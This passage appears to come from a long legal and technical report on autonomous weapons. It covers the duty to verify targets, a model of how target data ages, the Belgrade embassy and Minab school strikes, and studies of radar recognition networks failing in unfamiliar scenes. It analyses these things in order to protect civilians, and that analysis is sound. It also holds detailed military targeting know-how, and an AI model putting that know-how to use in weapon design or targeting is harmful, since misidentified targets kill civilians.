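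Sari uses this kind of process to take the duty of verification apart. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a missile launcher near a village. Verification has four parts:

- **Gathering information.** Aircraft photograph the vehicle and other sensors pick up its signals.
- **Assessing reliability.** Analysts ask how old the photographs are and whether an independent source agrees.
- **Legal characterisation.** A commander, with a lawyer's advice, decides that the launcher is a military objective and that no other rule protects it.
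- **Confirming the individual target.** The pilot makes sure that the vehicle in her sights is the launcher in the file, and not a lorry parked fifty metres away.

The treaty expressly states only the legal characterisation. Sari infers the other parts from its wording and from practice. Verifying something means testing it against evidence, so somebody must collect the evidence and judge its quality. The American manual lists a review of accuracy and reliability first among its feasible precautions, and the Danish manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. The need to confirm the individual target follows from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to the things the attacker will actually hit.

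NATO doctrine spreads these parts over the targeting cycle. Headquarters staff validate a target by examining a file, sometimes weeks before the attack. The last step is positive identification, which gives reasonable certainty that the object about to be struck is a valid military objective. Sari concludes that the duty is complete only at that step. He uses the doctrine as evidence of when the work is done, not as the source of the legal duty. This is sensible, because armies could otherwise change the law by rewriting their manuals.

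The duty to verify targets binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought this could only mean senior commanders. Under the British manual, the duty now extends to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, and the test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. An officer who sets the match threshold for tomorrow's mission probably passes that test, but an analyst who maintains the signal library for an entire air force probably doesn't, because she isn't planning any particular attack. She may therefore have no duty to verify the targets of future strikes, even though she decides a great deal about those strikes.

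### A class of targets or a particular object

Sari's whole argument about timing depends on the duty to verify applying to each particular object, but the treaty can be read another way. Article 51 bans attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective", and one could argue that a well-defined class, such as hostile air-defence radars in one district, is specific enough. Verifying the class before launch would then fulfil the duty, and people could keep the weapon lawful largely by updating what they know about targets.

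The class reading has some indirect support in the sources that Sari collects. A commentary on the ICRC's 1958 draft rules suggests that planners should ensure a target belongs to a category of generally recognised military importance. Sassòli accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the parameters and ensure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. Neither quite says that a class can be the objective. The 1958 commentary refers to a target that belongs to the category, and Sassòli is writing about how people may organise an attack.

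The evidence on the other side is stronger. At the trial of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept that enemy forces possibly being somewhere inside the walls was enough. They looked for credible intelligence about the targets and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges required the lawfulness of attacks to be assessed case by case, not decided by the character of the zones they hit. Israel's Supreme Court has required the army to have thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of any civilian it attacks for taking part in hostilities.

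The judges' reasoning is hard to limit to districts, although none of these courts was dealing with an autonomous weapon and a district is a much vaguer category than a type of radar. Sari also cites the Geneva drafts, which treat a weapon as autonomous unless people determine the specific target or group. The drafts support him less, because that passage is meant to define which weapons the text covers, not to interpret Article 51.

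Arithmetic also shows why a judgement about the class can't replace one about the object. Suppose an updated profile matches 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly matches 1 per cent of ordinary lorries. In a valley with 10 launchers and 20 lorries, about 98 per cent of matches will be launchers. In a district with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, the profile will match 9 or 10 launchers and about 10 lorries, so slightly fewer than half of the matches will be right. Launchers are equally lawful targets in both places, but in the district an attack on a match would fail even the Norwegian test, under which a target must be more likely than not to be lawful.

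### How a person and a weapon share the work

If the duty to verify applies to each particular object, an autonomous weapon must do some of the verifying, because no person is there when it finds the object. Sari works out how much two types of weapon must do. One is modelled on the Harpy, and the other is his hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, which searches for several classes of target at once.

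| Part of verification | Harpy-type weapon | SPICE-250-type weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library. The weapon senses emissions in its area. | People build profiles of several classes. The weapon searches for objects and detects them. |
| Assessing reliability | People set the certainty required. The weapon compares each signal with the library. | People set the certainty required. The weapon scores each object against learned visual features. |
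| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. | People decide this before launch for every class on the list. |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon matches the emission and dives. | The weapon classifies the object, ranks it against others and tracks it until the strike. |

In Sari's view, the Harpy's share is modest because the signal it detects defines the class, and because it strikes as soon as it has a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack. A weapon like the SPICE-250 has a larger share because it relies on proxy features and must keep track of the right object between detection and strike. If it also adjusted its own profiles or thresholds, it would begin to change the legal characterisation that people had made for it.

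Two entries in this scheme overstate what the weapon does. Comparing a signal with a library is a weak test of reliability. If analysts once recorded a harbour radar by mistake and labelled it hostile, the weapon will find an almost perfect match when it detects that radar. The high score doesn't measure the quality of the original evidence, so only people who go back to the recording can find the error.

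The legal characterisation isn't quite complete before launch either. Sari himself cites the view that commanders can't rely only on abstract categories, because an attack must bring a definite military advantage at the time. Little of the legal question is left open at launch for a hostile radar that is guiding missiles, since destroying it will nearly always bring an advantage, but most of it is still open for a lorry that the enemy has borrowed.

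### When the attack begins

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, so if a crew launches a Harpy at noon and it dives on a radar at eight in the evening, the attack began at noon. Sari objects that this timing comes from the assumption that people must make every legal assessment, and that the law of targeting contains no such assumption. The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't obviously describe a munition that is still circling. Sari reports that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, identified three possible starting points for an attack: when the crew activates the weapon and it starts matching, when it identifies a potential target, or when it selects an object for the use of force. They also left open how long a judgement made before launch stays valid.

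Sari argues that if people must complete all verification before activation, and if the last part concerns an object that nobody has found yet, no autonomous weapon could comply. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that result, but the ICRC doesn't, since it would allow autonomous weapons within limits. Sari's argument is that the ICRC must therefore let the weapon perform part of the verification.

The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows, at least for small areas. Suppose analysts have found all five vehicles in a valley that could trigger the weapon. All are enemy launchers, and nothing else can get in for twenty minutes. The commander doesn't know which one the weapon will hit first, but people have verified each of them individually. This works only if people have identified everything that could trigger the weapon while it is active. It also makes the weapon much less autonomous, and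 under the Geneva definition perhaps not autonomous at all, because people have identified the group. The ICRC still faces the dilemma when a weapon searches a large area for launchers that nobody has located.

Writers disagree about whether the law lets a machine perform the last part. Sari argues that Article 57 binds people but doesn't prescribe the instruments they use. Pilots already rely on electronic systems that tell friend from foe. He also argues that the French text of the treaty isn't confined to natural persons, but this is less convincing, because it would be surprising if diplomats in 1977 had meant to address machines. Damian Copeland disagrees with Sari, arguing that words such as "doubt" presuppose a human mind. Sari replies that a weapon gives effect to the rule on doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence in a match is too low. That is a fair reply for radars, but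 it fails for the borrowed lorry, because the doubt there is about who is using the lorry.

Sari argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires people to verify the target themselves if they could feasibly do so with greater confidence than the weapon could, other things being equal. A crew with a working video link and enough time should therefore look at the target. The weapon may do all the verifying only if it can meet the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. His position is stricter than the ICRC's in that the duty continues after launch, but more permissive in that a machine may complete it.

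The Geneva drafts did not settle the matter. The June 2026 version called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could mean either that a person must make every legal assessment or only that a person must be responsible for it.

### Proportionality after activation

Suppose a Harpy's search area contains two enemy radars with identical signals, one on a bare hill and one beside a block of flats. Either could therefore be the target, and the expected harm to civilians depends on which one the weapon attacks.

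Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has selected its target, because until then there is no particular harm to weigh against a particular advantage. He argues that the same is true of the duties to choose the weapon and method that minimise civilian harm and to prefer the less dangerous of two similar objectives. People therefore can't fully meet any of these duties at launch.

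This overstates what a planner needs to know, because she can consider the worst case. If the strike with the greatest expected harm and the smallest advantage would still be proportionate, every other strike would be too, so she doesn't have to know which will happen. With the flats in the area, the worst case would probably be disproportionate, so she has to redraw the area to exclude them. The treaty's wording supports judging in advance, since it bars planners from launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. But Sari is right that this judgement can go out of date during a long flight, and that the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch.

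He sets out three ways to meet the remaining duties. In the first, the weapon sends what it has sensed to an operator, who weighs the harm and decides whether to strike. This takes time and needs a communications link, and the weapon is no longer autonomous for that strike. It also needs the right sensor, because a camera can show an operator the flats but a receiver that picks up only radar signals can't.

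The second is to leave the weighing to the weapon. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and he thinks present AI systems cannot make the contextual value judgements it requires. Even with better reasoning, the weapon would still need information on how many people live in the flats and what its own side plans to do next, which Sassòli said people would have to keep supplying.

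The third is to have the weapon disengage whenever it detects a risk of harm to civilians, so that it never has to weigh anything. This option requires the least from the technology but makes the weapon the least useful. It may work for people in some environments, but it is harder to apply to civilian objects, because there is a wall, a car or a field of crops near almost everything. Lieblich had already objected to weapons that freeze in complex situations, because recognising complexity takes discretion. He is right about an instruction as open as "stop if the situation is complicated". But a weapon with a suitable sensor would not have to judge anything to follow an instruction to stop if a person appears within 200 metres, though this instruction would halt many lawful attacks.

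### What updating can do for each part

Updating contributes most to the first two parts of verification. People gather nearly all of a weapon's information about a class of target beforehand, and the weapon's own sensors add only what is in front of them. People also do the deeper work on reliability when they recheck old recordings, learn which civilian vehicles wrongly fit the launcher profile, and raise the threshold accordingly.

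Stored information about targets can almost settle the legal status of objects that are military by nature, though attacking them must still offer a military advantage at the time. For objects that are military by use, it can record that the enemy often uses a certain model of lorry, but however detailed that record is, it cannot establish that a particular lorry is being used for military purposes.

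Updating what people know about targets can't confirm an individual target. A better profile makes the weapon's confirmation more reliable, much as better training makes a pilot's identification more reliable, but somebody or something still has to confirm the target at the time. To protect whatever is next to the target, people need to update the limits on the weapon's use. An analyst who learns before launch that displaced families have moved into an empty school can have the district removed from the search area. This protects the families from an attack on the radar across the street, even if the weapon would have identified the radar correctly.

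## Whether updates can keep pace with changes in legal status

If displaced families move into an empty school, an analyst can protect them only if she learns of it in time. That depends on how long an object's legal status lasts and how long news of a change takes to reach the weapon or the people who launch it. There is usually plenty of time for a hostile radar, but there may be almost none for a lorry that an army has borrowed for the morning, and the weapon's own sensors can't make up for the missing news.

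### Changes that a sensor cannot detect

Suppose a covered lorry drives twenty soldiers to the front at eight in the morning and brings twenty villagers back at noon. It has the same outline and engine heat on both journeys and weighs about the same, so the sensor readings barely differ. Yet an attack may be lawful on the way out and would not be on the way back.

Retraining can't teach a network to tell a lorry full of soldiers from one full of villagers when the two look the same. If engineers gave it a thousand images of each, they would be attaching opposite labels to identical pictures. The network could learn at most how common each label was in the training data, which wouldn't help it determine who is in a particular lorry.

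Only information about place, time and use distinguishes the two journeys. An intelligence officer may know that lorries leaving a certain barracks before dawn carry troops, or a drone crew may have watched the soldiers climb in. Planners can write some of this into the weapon's limits of use, for example by permitting attacks on lorries only on the road from the barracks between five and six in the morning. But place and time are proxies for use, and a baker who delivers to the barracks may drive the same road at half past five. A lorry's legal status depends on its use, which somebody has to observe, and that observation can start to go out of date as soon as the observer stops watching.

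People's legal status also changes with context and conduct, as Kayser and Pletsch (2023) note in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

Some changes of status leave traces. When a government turns part of a barracks into a school, builders put up walls and gates and mark out a playground. A satellite can photograph these, but a receiver that detects only radio signals would miss them. Brief changes tend to leave the fewest traces, because people don't build a playground for a use that will last four hours. The changes that happen fastest are therefore often the hardest to see.

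### A model of ageing information

A simple model shows how much the speed of updating matters. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

Suppose an analyst has established that an object is a military objective, and that its status changes from then on at a constant rate of r per hour, so its military use lasts 1/r hours on average. The information is L hours old when technicians load it. Updates come every T hours, and the strike happens at a random time between two updates.

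The chance that the status has survived for a given number of hours, a, is e^(−ra). At the moment of the strike, the information is somewhere between L and L + T hours old, with every age in that range equally likely. Averaging over the range gives the chance that the status has changed since someone gathered the information:

1 − e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

The term e^(−rL) accounts for the delay before loading, and the fraction accounts for the time between loading and the strike. The table applies the formula to a requisitioned lorry whose military use lasts 3 hours on average, and to a type of radar that keeps its status for 10,000 hours, or a little over a year.

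| Object | Age of information when loaded (L) | Time between updates (T) | Chance that status has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 6 hours | 24 hours | 98% |
| Lorry | 6 hours | 1 hour | 88% |
| Lorry | 30 minutes | 24 hours | 89% |
| Lorry | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 28% |
| Radar | 6 hours | 24 hours | 0.2% |

If technicians load updates once a day and the information is already six hours old, the lorry's military use has almost certainly ended. Loading updates every hour hardly helps if analysts still need six hours to process a report, nor does faster analysis if updates are still loaded once a day. Even when both delays are short, the lorry's status has changed more than a quarter of the time.

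The lorry's figure would fall to 5 per cent only if the information were no more than about nine minutes old when the weapon strikes. Somebody would practically have to be watching the lorry, and that person could approve the strike directly. For objects like this, updating is therefore safe only when it is close to the human approval it was supposed to replace.

Faster updates would make little difference for the radar. Hourly updates would cut its figure from 0.2 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, but at that level a false match would probably be a much more likely cause of a mistaken strike. The radar's status lasts more than 3,000 times as long as the lorry's, and no realistic improvement in an army's procedures could make up that difference. This supports the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature, at least as a rule of thumb.

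### Where the model goes wrong

The formula counts the lorry's status as changed once its first military use has ended, even if the army has since taken the lorry back. Suppose its civilian spells last nine hours on average, so that it spends a quarter of its time in military use. In the slowest case, the chance that it is civilian at the moment of the strike is then about 75 per cent, rather than the 98 per cent the formula gives. By that point the original sighting is no more useful to the analyst than knowing the average share of time such lorries spend in military use.

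The model also overstates how well updating would work. It follows one lorry that somebody saw carrying troops, whereas a target profile covers every lorry of that type, including thousands that no army has ever used. The percentages show how quickly knowledge of one vehicle goes out of date, not how many of a weapon's strikes would be unlawful, which also depends on what else is on the road.

Commanders also choose when to strike. One who waits for a fresh report and attacks immediately avoids most of the delay between updates. With half-hour-old information and an immediate strike, the figure for the lorry falls from 28 per cent to about 15. This is a good reason to launch short flights soon after an update, but it doesn't help with a weapon that may circle for hours before it finds a target.

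The assumption of a constant rate is the model's most serious weakness, because changes in status come in clusters. An army might keep a hundred requisitioned lorries for a month and then, in one afternoon, hand them all over to civilians leaving the city. Averaged over the month, each lorry changes status about once in 720 hours. With daily updates and six-hour-old information, the model gives a 2.5 per cent chance that a weapon's information about a lorry is out of date. On the afternoon of the evacuation, the chance is close to 100 per cent for a weapon carrying that morning's information.

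This can also happen with radars. If a general surrenders a whole air-defence regiment, the crews of all its radars gain protection at once, and some of the radars may still be transmitting.

Changes in legal status also tend to cluster during or just after heavy fighting, because that is when most retreats, evacuations and surrenders happen. Armies launch the most weapons at these times, and analysts have the least time. An average rate of change taken over quiet months would make a commander overconfident. It would be better to ask what single event could change the status of many objects at once, and to stop launching weapons against those objects when such an event looks likely.

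### When the link to the weapon fails

The model depends on updates arriving until the strike. A weapon can lose contact with its users if an enemy jams the link, hills block it, or the weapon flies out of range. It then has only the last update it received for the rest of the flight.

If the weapon loses contact just after receiving half-hour-old information and finds its target four hours later, the same assumed rates give a 78 per cent chance that the lorry's status has changed, but a chance of less than 0.05 per cent for the radar. The loss of contact may still matter a great deal for people near the radar, since families could have moved into the building next door during those four hours.

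Losing contact with a weapon does not in itself breach the duty to cancel an attack, because the law requires only what is feasible. But a planner who expects jamming has to judge the attack as though no updates will arrive after launch. This will usually mean a shorter flight, a smaller area or a kind of target whose legal status is less likely to change.

Designers can also make the weapon's permission to strike expire unless a person renews it. With a ten-minute limit, a weapon that lost contact would stop attacking within ten minutes and return or disarm itself. But an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link for ten minutes. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working under jamming, so commanders will be tempted to set long limits.

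A reasonable time limit depends on the target. If a commander would accept a one in a thousand chance that an object's status had changed since it was last confirmed, the limit under the model is ten hours for the radar and eleven seconds for the lorry. A single expiry time for every target in a weapon's library would therefore be either too short to be useful for radars or dangerously long for lorries. The ICRC's fallback, a weapon that destroys or disables itself, must be timed just as carefully.

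A message cancelling an attack can be very short, so it may get through when video can't. But if the weapon can't reply, its users don't know whether the message arrived. They may have to warn people on the ground, if they can, or wait. The lack of a reply also affects later missions, because the analysts preparing the next update can't find out what the weapon struck.

Keeping pace with changes in legal status is mostly not a problem for weapons that stay beside their users. As Kayser and Pletsch point out, the crew of a fixed defensive system such as the Phalanx is in the same surroundings as the weapon, so the crew can notice a change and adjust the system or switch it off. Many of the autonomous weapons now in use are fixed in place, according to the ICRC. Their record is therefore weak evidence about weapons that fly far from anyone who could notice a change.

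### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Some of the best public evidence on outdated target information comes from two American attacks, one in 1999 and one in 2026. In both, people chose the targets in advance, and the bombs and missiles went where people had sent them. The attacks are therefore evidence about how well people keep target information current, which updating depends on, but not about how well an autonomous weapon would recognise anything.

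On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director George Tenet's testimony to a committee of Congress that July, describes three basic failures: the method of locating the headquarters was severely flawed, none of the databases for checking targets contained the embassy's correct location, and nobody who reviewed the target noticed either mistake.

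The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that a CIA officer apparently had the right street address for the targeted agency but mislocated it by working from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. Mapping specialists then determined the coordinates of the building he had marked, and the bombs hit it accurately.

The Chinese embassy in Belgrade had moved in 1996 to the building that was later bombed. According to a Pentagon official quoted in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, a 1997 map still placed the embassy in old Belgrade and showed an unidentified building at the new site. The official said the military relied on databases because any map is out of date within a day or a week. But nobody had recorded the move in the databases either. A reporter at the briefing asked about American officials who had visited the new embassy in the three years between the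 move and the bombing without getting the records changed.

Old information disabled the check that should have caught the officer's mistake, though it did not lead him to the wrong building. An article reproduced in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000), a bulletin on government secrecy, nevertheless calls the failure to update the database the most critical error. That seems fair, since people will always make some mistakes in locating targets, and a correct entry for the embassy would probably have exposed this one.

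The embassy was legally protected both before and after it moved, and only its address changed. The case shows why people need to update information about what a weapon must avoid as carefully as information about targets. Even if engineers added a new hostile radar to a signal library every week, those updates would not protect a clinic whose opening nobody had recorded.

The United States gave China the same three-part explanation in June 1999, in a statement reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015). China rejected it and said the Americans must have known where the embassy was, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The American account explains the error in detail, but it comes from the government that carried out the bombing.

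Tenet told his staff not to use stretched resources or time pressure as an excuse, and later described the bombing as a painful wake-up call about keeping databases current. The United States made a similar mistake almost 27 years later.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. American target records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

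The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold their inquiry report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most details of the inquiry therefore come from officials who spoke anonymously. The role of old data is better established than the rest, because US officials have acknowledged it and a UN investigation reached the same conclusion.

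The school had once been part of the base. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when the site gained a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. By 2018, a football pitch and play markings were visible on satellite images that anyone could buy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a software tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database.

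The model also assumes that each update replaces old information with new. Here, people kept examining the school, but the entry that mattered to the attack stayed the same. If the military had judged its target records by the number of reviews, the school's entry would have looked like one of the better maintained.

The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. The Government Accountability Office said in 2020 that it could not meet current needs. The military is years behind schedule in replacing it, and under the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the old database is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists.

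*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, reports that some of the military's software flagged old records for rechecking, but commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every fixed site.

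They were under great pressure, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence for commanders, had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school.

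The public reports don't show that AI chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes. People had the final say. They could have discovered the mistake by comparing recent satellite photographs with older ones, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. This gives defenders of updating some support. Human approval of every strike, often treated as the safer alternative to updating, failed to prevent the mistake at Minab because the reviewers' records were wrong.

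### What the UN investigators concluded

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission held that failing to update the targeting databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence. In its view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, so the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission is not a court, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its report.

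Lawyers have criticised the war-crimes part of the report. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

Whether anyone committed a crime depends largely on what particular people knew. If CNN's account of the alerts is right, some commanders knew that their information was old, but this doesn't mean they knew the building was a school. A failure to verify the target is easier to establish, because a state can breach its duty to verify without anyone intending harm. Commercial satellite images had shown the school for years, so a check was clearly feasible at some point before the campaign, even if it was not feasible in the campaign's last few days.

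### Slow changes and old records

Refreshing mobile targets first makes sense, since information about them goes out of date fastest. But slow changes matter too if nobody checks for long enough. Suppose military sites keep their status for 100 years on average, again an invented figure. After ten years, the chance that a particular site has changed is 9.5 per cent, the same as for the lorry after 18 minutes. On a list of 1,000 such sites, about 95 would no longer match their records.

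An army can't easily clear a backlog of outdated target information once a war is near. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, American intelligence agencies began updating their outdated information on several thousand targets there, and they took more than a year to update the critical parts. If the total was about 4,000 targets, they updated roughly ten a day. At that rate, rechecking the targets struck on the first day of the Iran campaign would have taken over three months.

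One remedy would be to make old records expire, so that nobody could select a target until an analyst had rechecked its record. This would be much stronger than an alert that a busy commander can dismiss, and would probably have kept the school off the target list. It would also have removed a large share of the other targets, giving commanders who wanted to strike quickly a strong reason to seek exemptions.

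AI may make rechecking take much less work. After the attack, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and they have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. In June 2026 the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project, and targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as online maps will flag errors for people to examine. Such checks could work very well for a school, because a playground stays in one place and anyone can photograph it. They would not help with the lorry that took soldiers to the front at eight, because the villagers may be on board before anyone has recorded the first journey.

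## Whether recognition stays reliable in new surroundings

An autonomous weapon can also strike the wrong thing even when every record of legal status is correct. Snow may make a tank look quite different to a sensor, and a combine harvester may look enough like a tank to be identified as one. Engineers can measure such errors in tests if the test conditions resemble those where the weapon will operate.

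Much of the recent public evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from an aircraft or satellite, even at night and through cloud. Researchers tested laboratory systems, not fielded weapons, so their results are better evidence of why recognition fails than of how often a particular weapon would fail.

### Why a familiar object stops matching

A recognition network learns whatever separates the classes in its training examples. If every tank in the training images stands on grass and every lorry on tarmac, the network may learn to tell them apart by the ground beneath them.

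The same vehicle can look different from one radar image to the next. In a radar image, a vehicle is largely a set of bright points where its surfaces and corners reflect the signal strongly. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a small change in the radar's angle can alter which points dominate, as can a turned turret, a different load or camouflage. Two images of the same tank may then have less in common than an image of the tank and one of a lorry. The ground also affects the image. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a large collection of radar images, shows that the same vehicle at the same angle produces visibly different signatures in different scenes.

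Other sensors have similar problems. Infrared cameras work in the dark, but a parked vehicle that is warmer than the road at midnight may be cooler than the road at noon. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists time of day, altitude, viewpoint, weather and the sensor itself among the differences between collections of infrared drone images. Distance matters too. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes a test on US Army thermal images of military vehicles in which engineers train a network on images taken at shorter ranges and test it on images taken at longer ones.

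### An experiment with the vehicle removed

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how far a change of scene lowers accuracy and how much of the accuracy came from the vehicle itself. The study used the ATRNet-STAR images, which show 40 types of civilian car, bus, van and truck. Shaya trained a standard image network on about 20,000 images from two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on about 78,000 from a factory area, a town and woodland. In separate runs, the network received only the vehicle or only the background, with the rest of the image blacked out.

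| What the network received | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. In the training scenes, the network could name the vehicle three times out of four from an image that didn't contain it, presumably because each type had stood on its own patches of ground. In new scenes the background misled the network, so accuracy rose by 8 points when Shaya blacked out the background. But the network that received only the vehicle also lost about two-thirds of its accuracy in new scenes. Reliance on the background explains only a small part of the fall, so engineers can't solve the problem just by cropping the images.

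The network had to tell 40 civilian models apart, and confusing two kinds of car is a much smaller mistake than confusing a bus with a tank. It had also trained on only two scenes, both simple. The figures therefore do not mean that a weapon would be wrong three times out of four in a new town. The result is still worrying, because the 96.8 per cent score gave no sign of the drop. It also gives a technical reason for the American rule that a substantially different operating environment can require fresh approval from senior officials, even if the software has not changed.

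A network with more training on radar images did no better. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. The official benchmark ranks the two networks in the opposite order, so which one scored higher here means little, but both do badly. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X was more accurate than the other network in familiar conditions, which suggests that it relied more on the background.

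Accuracy also depended heavily on the angle from which the radar looked down. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Training at more angles did not help if the total number of images stayed the same, because each angle then got fewer. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45 degrees, but one that split the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees scored 64. More data at every angle might change the result, but Shaya did not test this.

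People planning an update usually know roughly how steep the weapon's downward view of its targets will be, so they can apply this result by checking whether they have training images from close to that angle. They have less control over the weather or what stands behind the vehicle.

### Objects missing from the library

An ordinary classifier has to put every object into one of the classes it learned, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the problem, explains. The last step of the calculation can also make a poor choice look certain. The network gives each class a raw score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

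confidence in class k = e^(z_k) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all classes)

The confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network has two classes, tanks and lorries. A real tank scores 12 as a tank and 7 as a lorry, which gives 99.3 per cent confidence that it is a tank. A combine harvester fits both classes badly and scores 3 as a tank and −2 as a lorry. The difference is still 5, so the confidence is the same. Raising the match threshold to 99 per cent would not exclude the harvester.

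A signal library like the Harpy's has an advantage in new surroundings because a detected signal may match nothing in the library. The weapon can still misidentify an unrecorded civilian transmitter as a listed radar if their signals are similar.

Engineers can add a separate score meant to flag unfamiliar objects, but how well it works varies from place to place. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six networks on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left one type out of the training, then compared the networks' uncertainty about that type with their uncertainty about the familiar ones. They measured the chance that an unfamiliar ship gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

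When they left tankers out of one dataset, the ordinary confidence figure reached only 42.5 per cent with the best network. More often than not, the networks gave tankers higher confidence than ships they had trained on. A different score, based on how far an image lies from the average of each known class, reached 88 per cent. But on the second dataset, which came from another satellite, the same kind of score reached only 48 per cent for tankers. Anyone who installs a warning for unfamiliar objects therefore has to test it in each new setting as well.

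The most dangerous unfamiliar objects are those that closely resemble a known class. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that many detection methods accept such objects with high confidence, and that a more capable network can make this worse. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the network has chosen, instead of applying one threshold to every class. It substantially reduced false acceptances on sets of ordinary images, including birds and aircraft. This is promising, but those images are very different from radar data in which an agricultural machine resembles a missile launcher.

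An incomplete update can create this problem. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of ten other types at only one of those angles, then tested it at the angle the ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the ten types 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle. It labelled nearly 90 per cent of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30, whereas random guessing would have done so 75 per cent of the time. Shaya's explanation is that the network seems to have learned that any image from the new angle must show one of the types it was trained on at that angle.

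All of these vehicles were civilian, but the same problem could affect a weapon. Analysts preparing for a new mission will naturally collect images of enemy vehicles first. If they add images of tanks and launchers from the new angle and leave buses and fire engines for later, the update could make the network more likely to mistake a bus for a launcher.

Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. For each class the network might choose, the software would compare the angle of the current image with the nearest angle in the library, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap was large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold fire instead, even on some genuine targets. But the check would not require a better network, only a record of the angles at which people collected the training images.

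### What new images repaired

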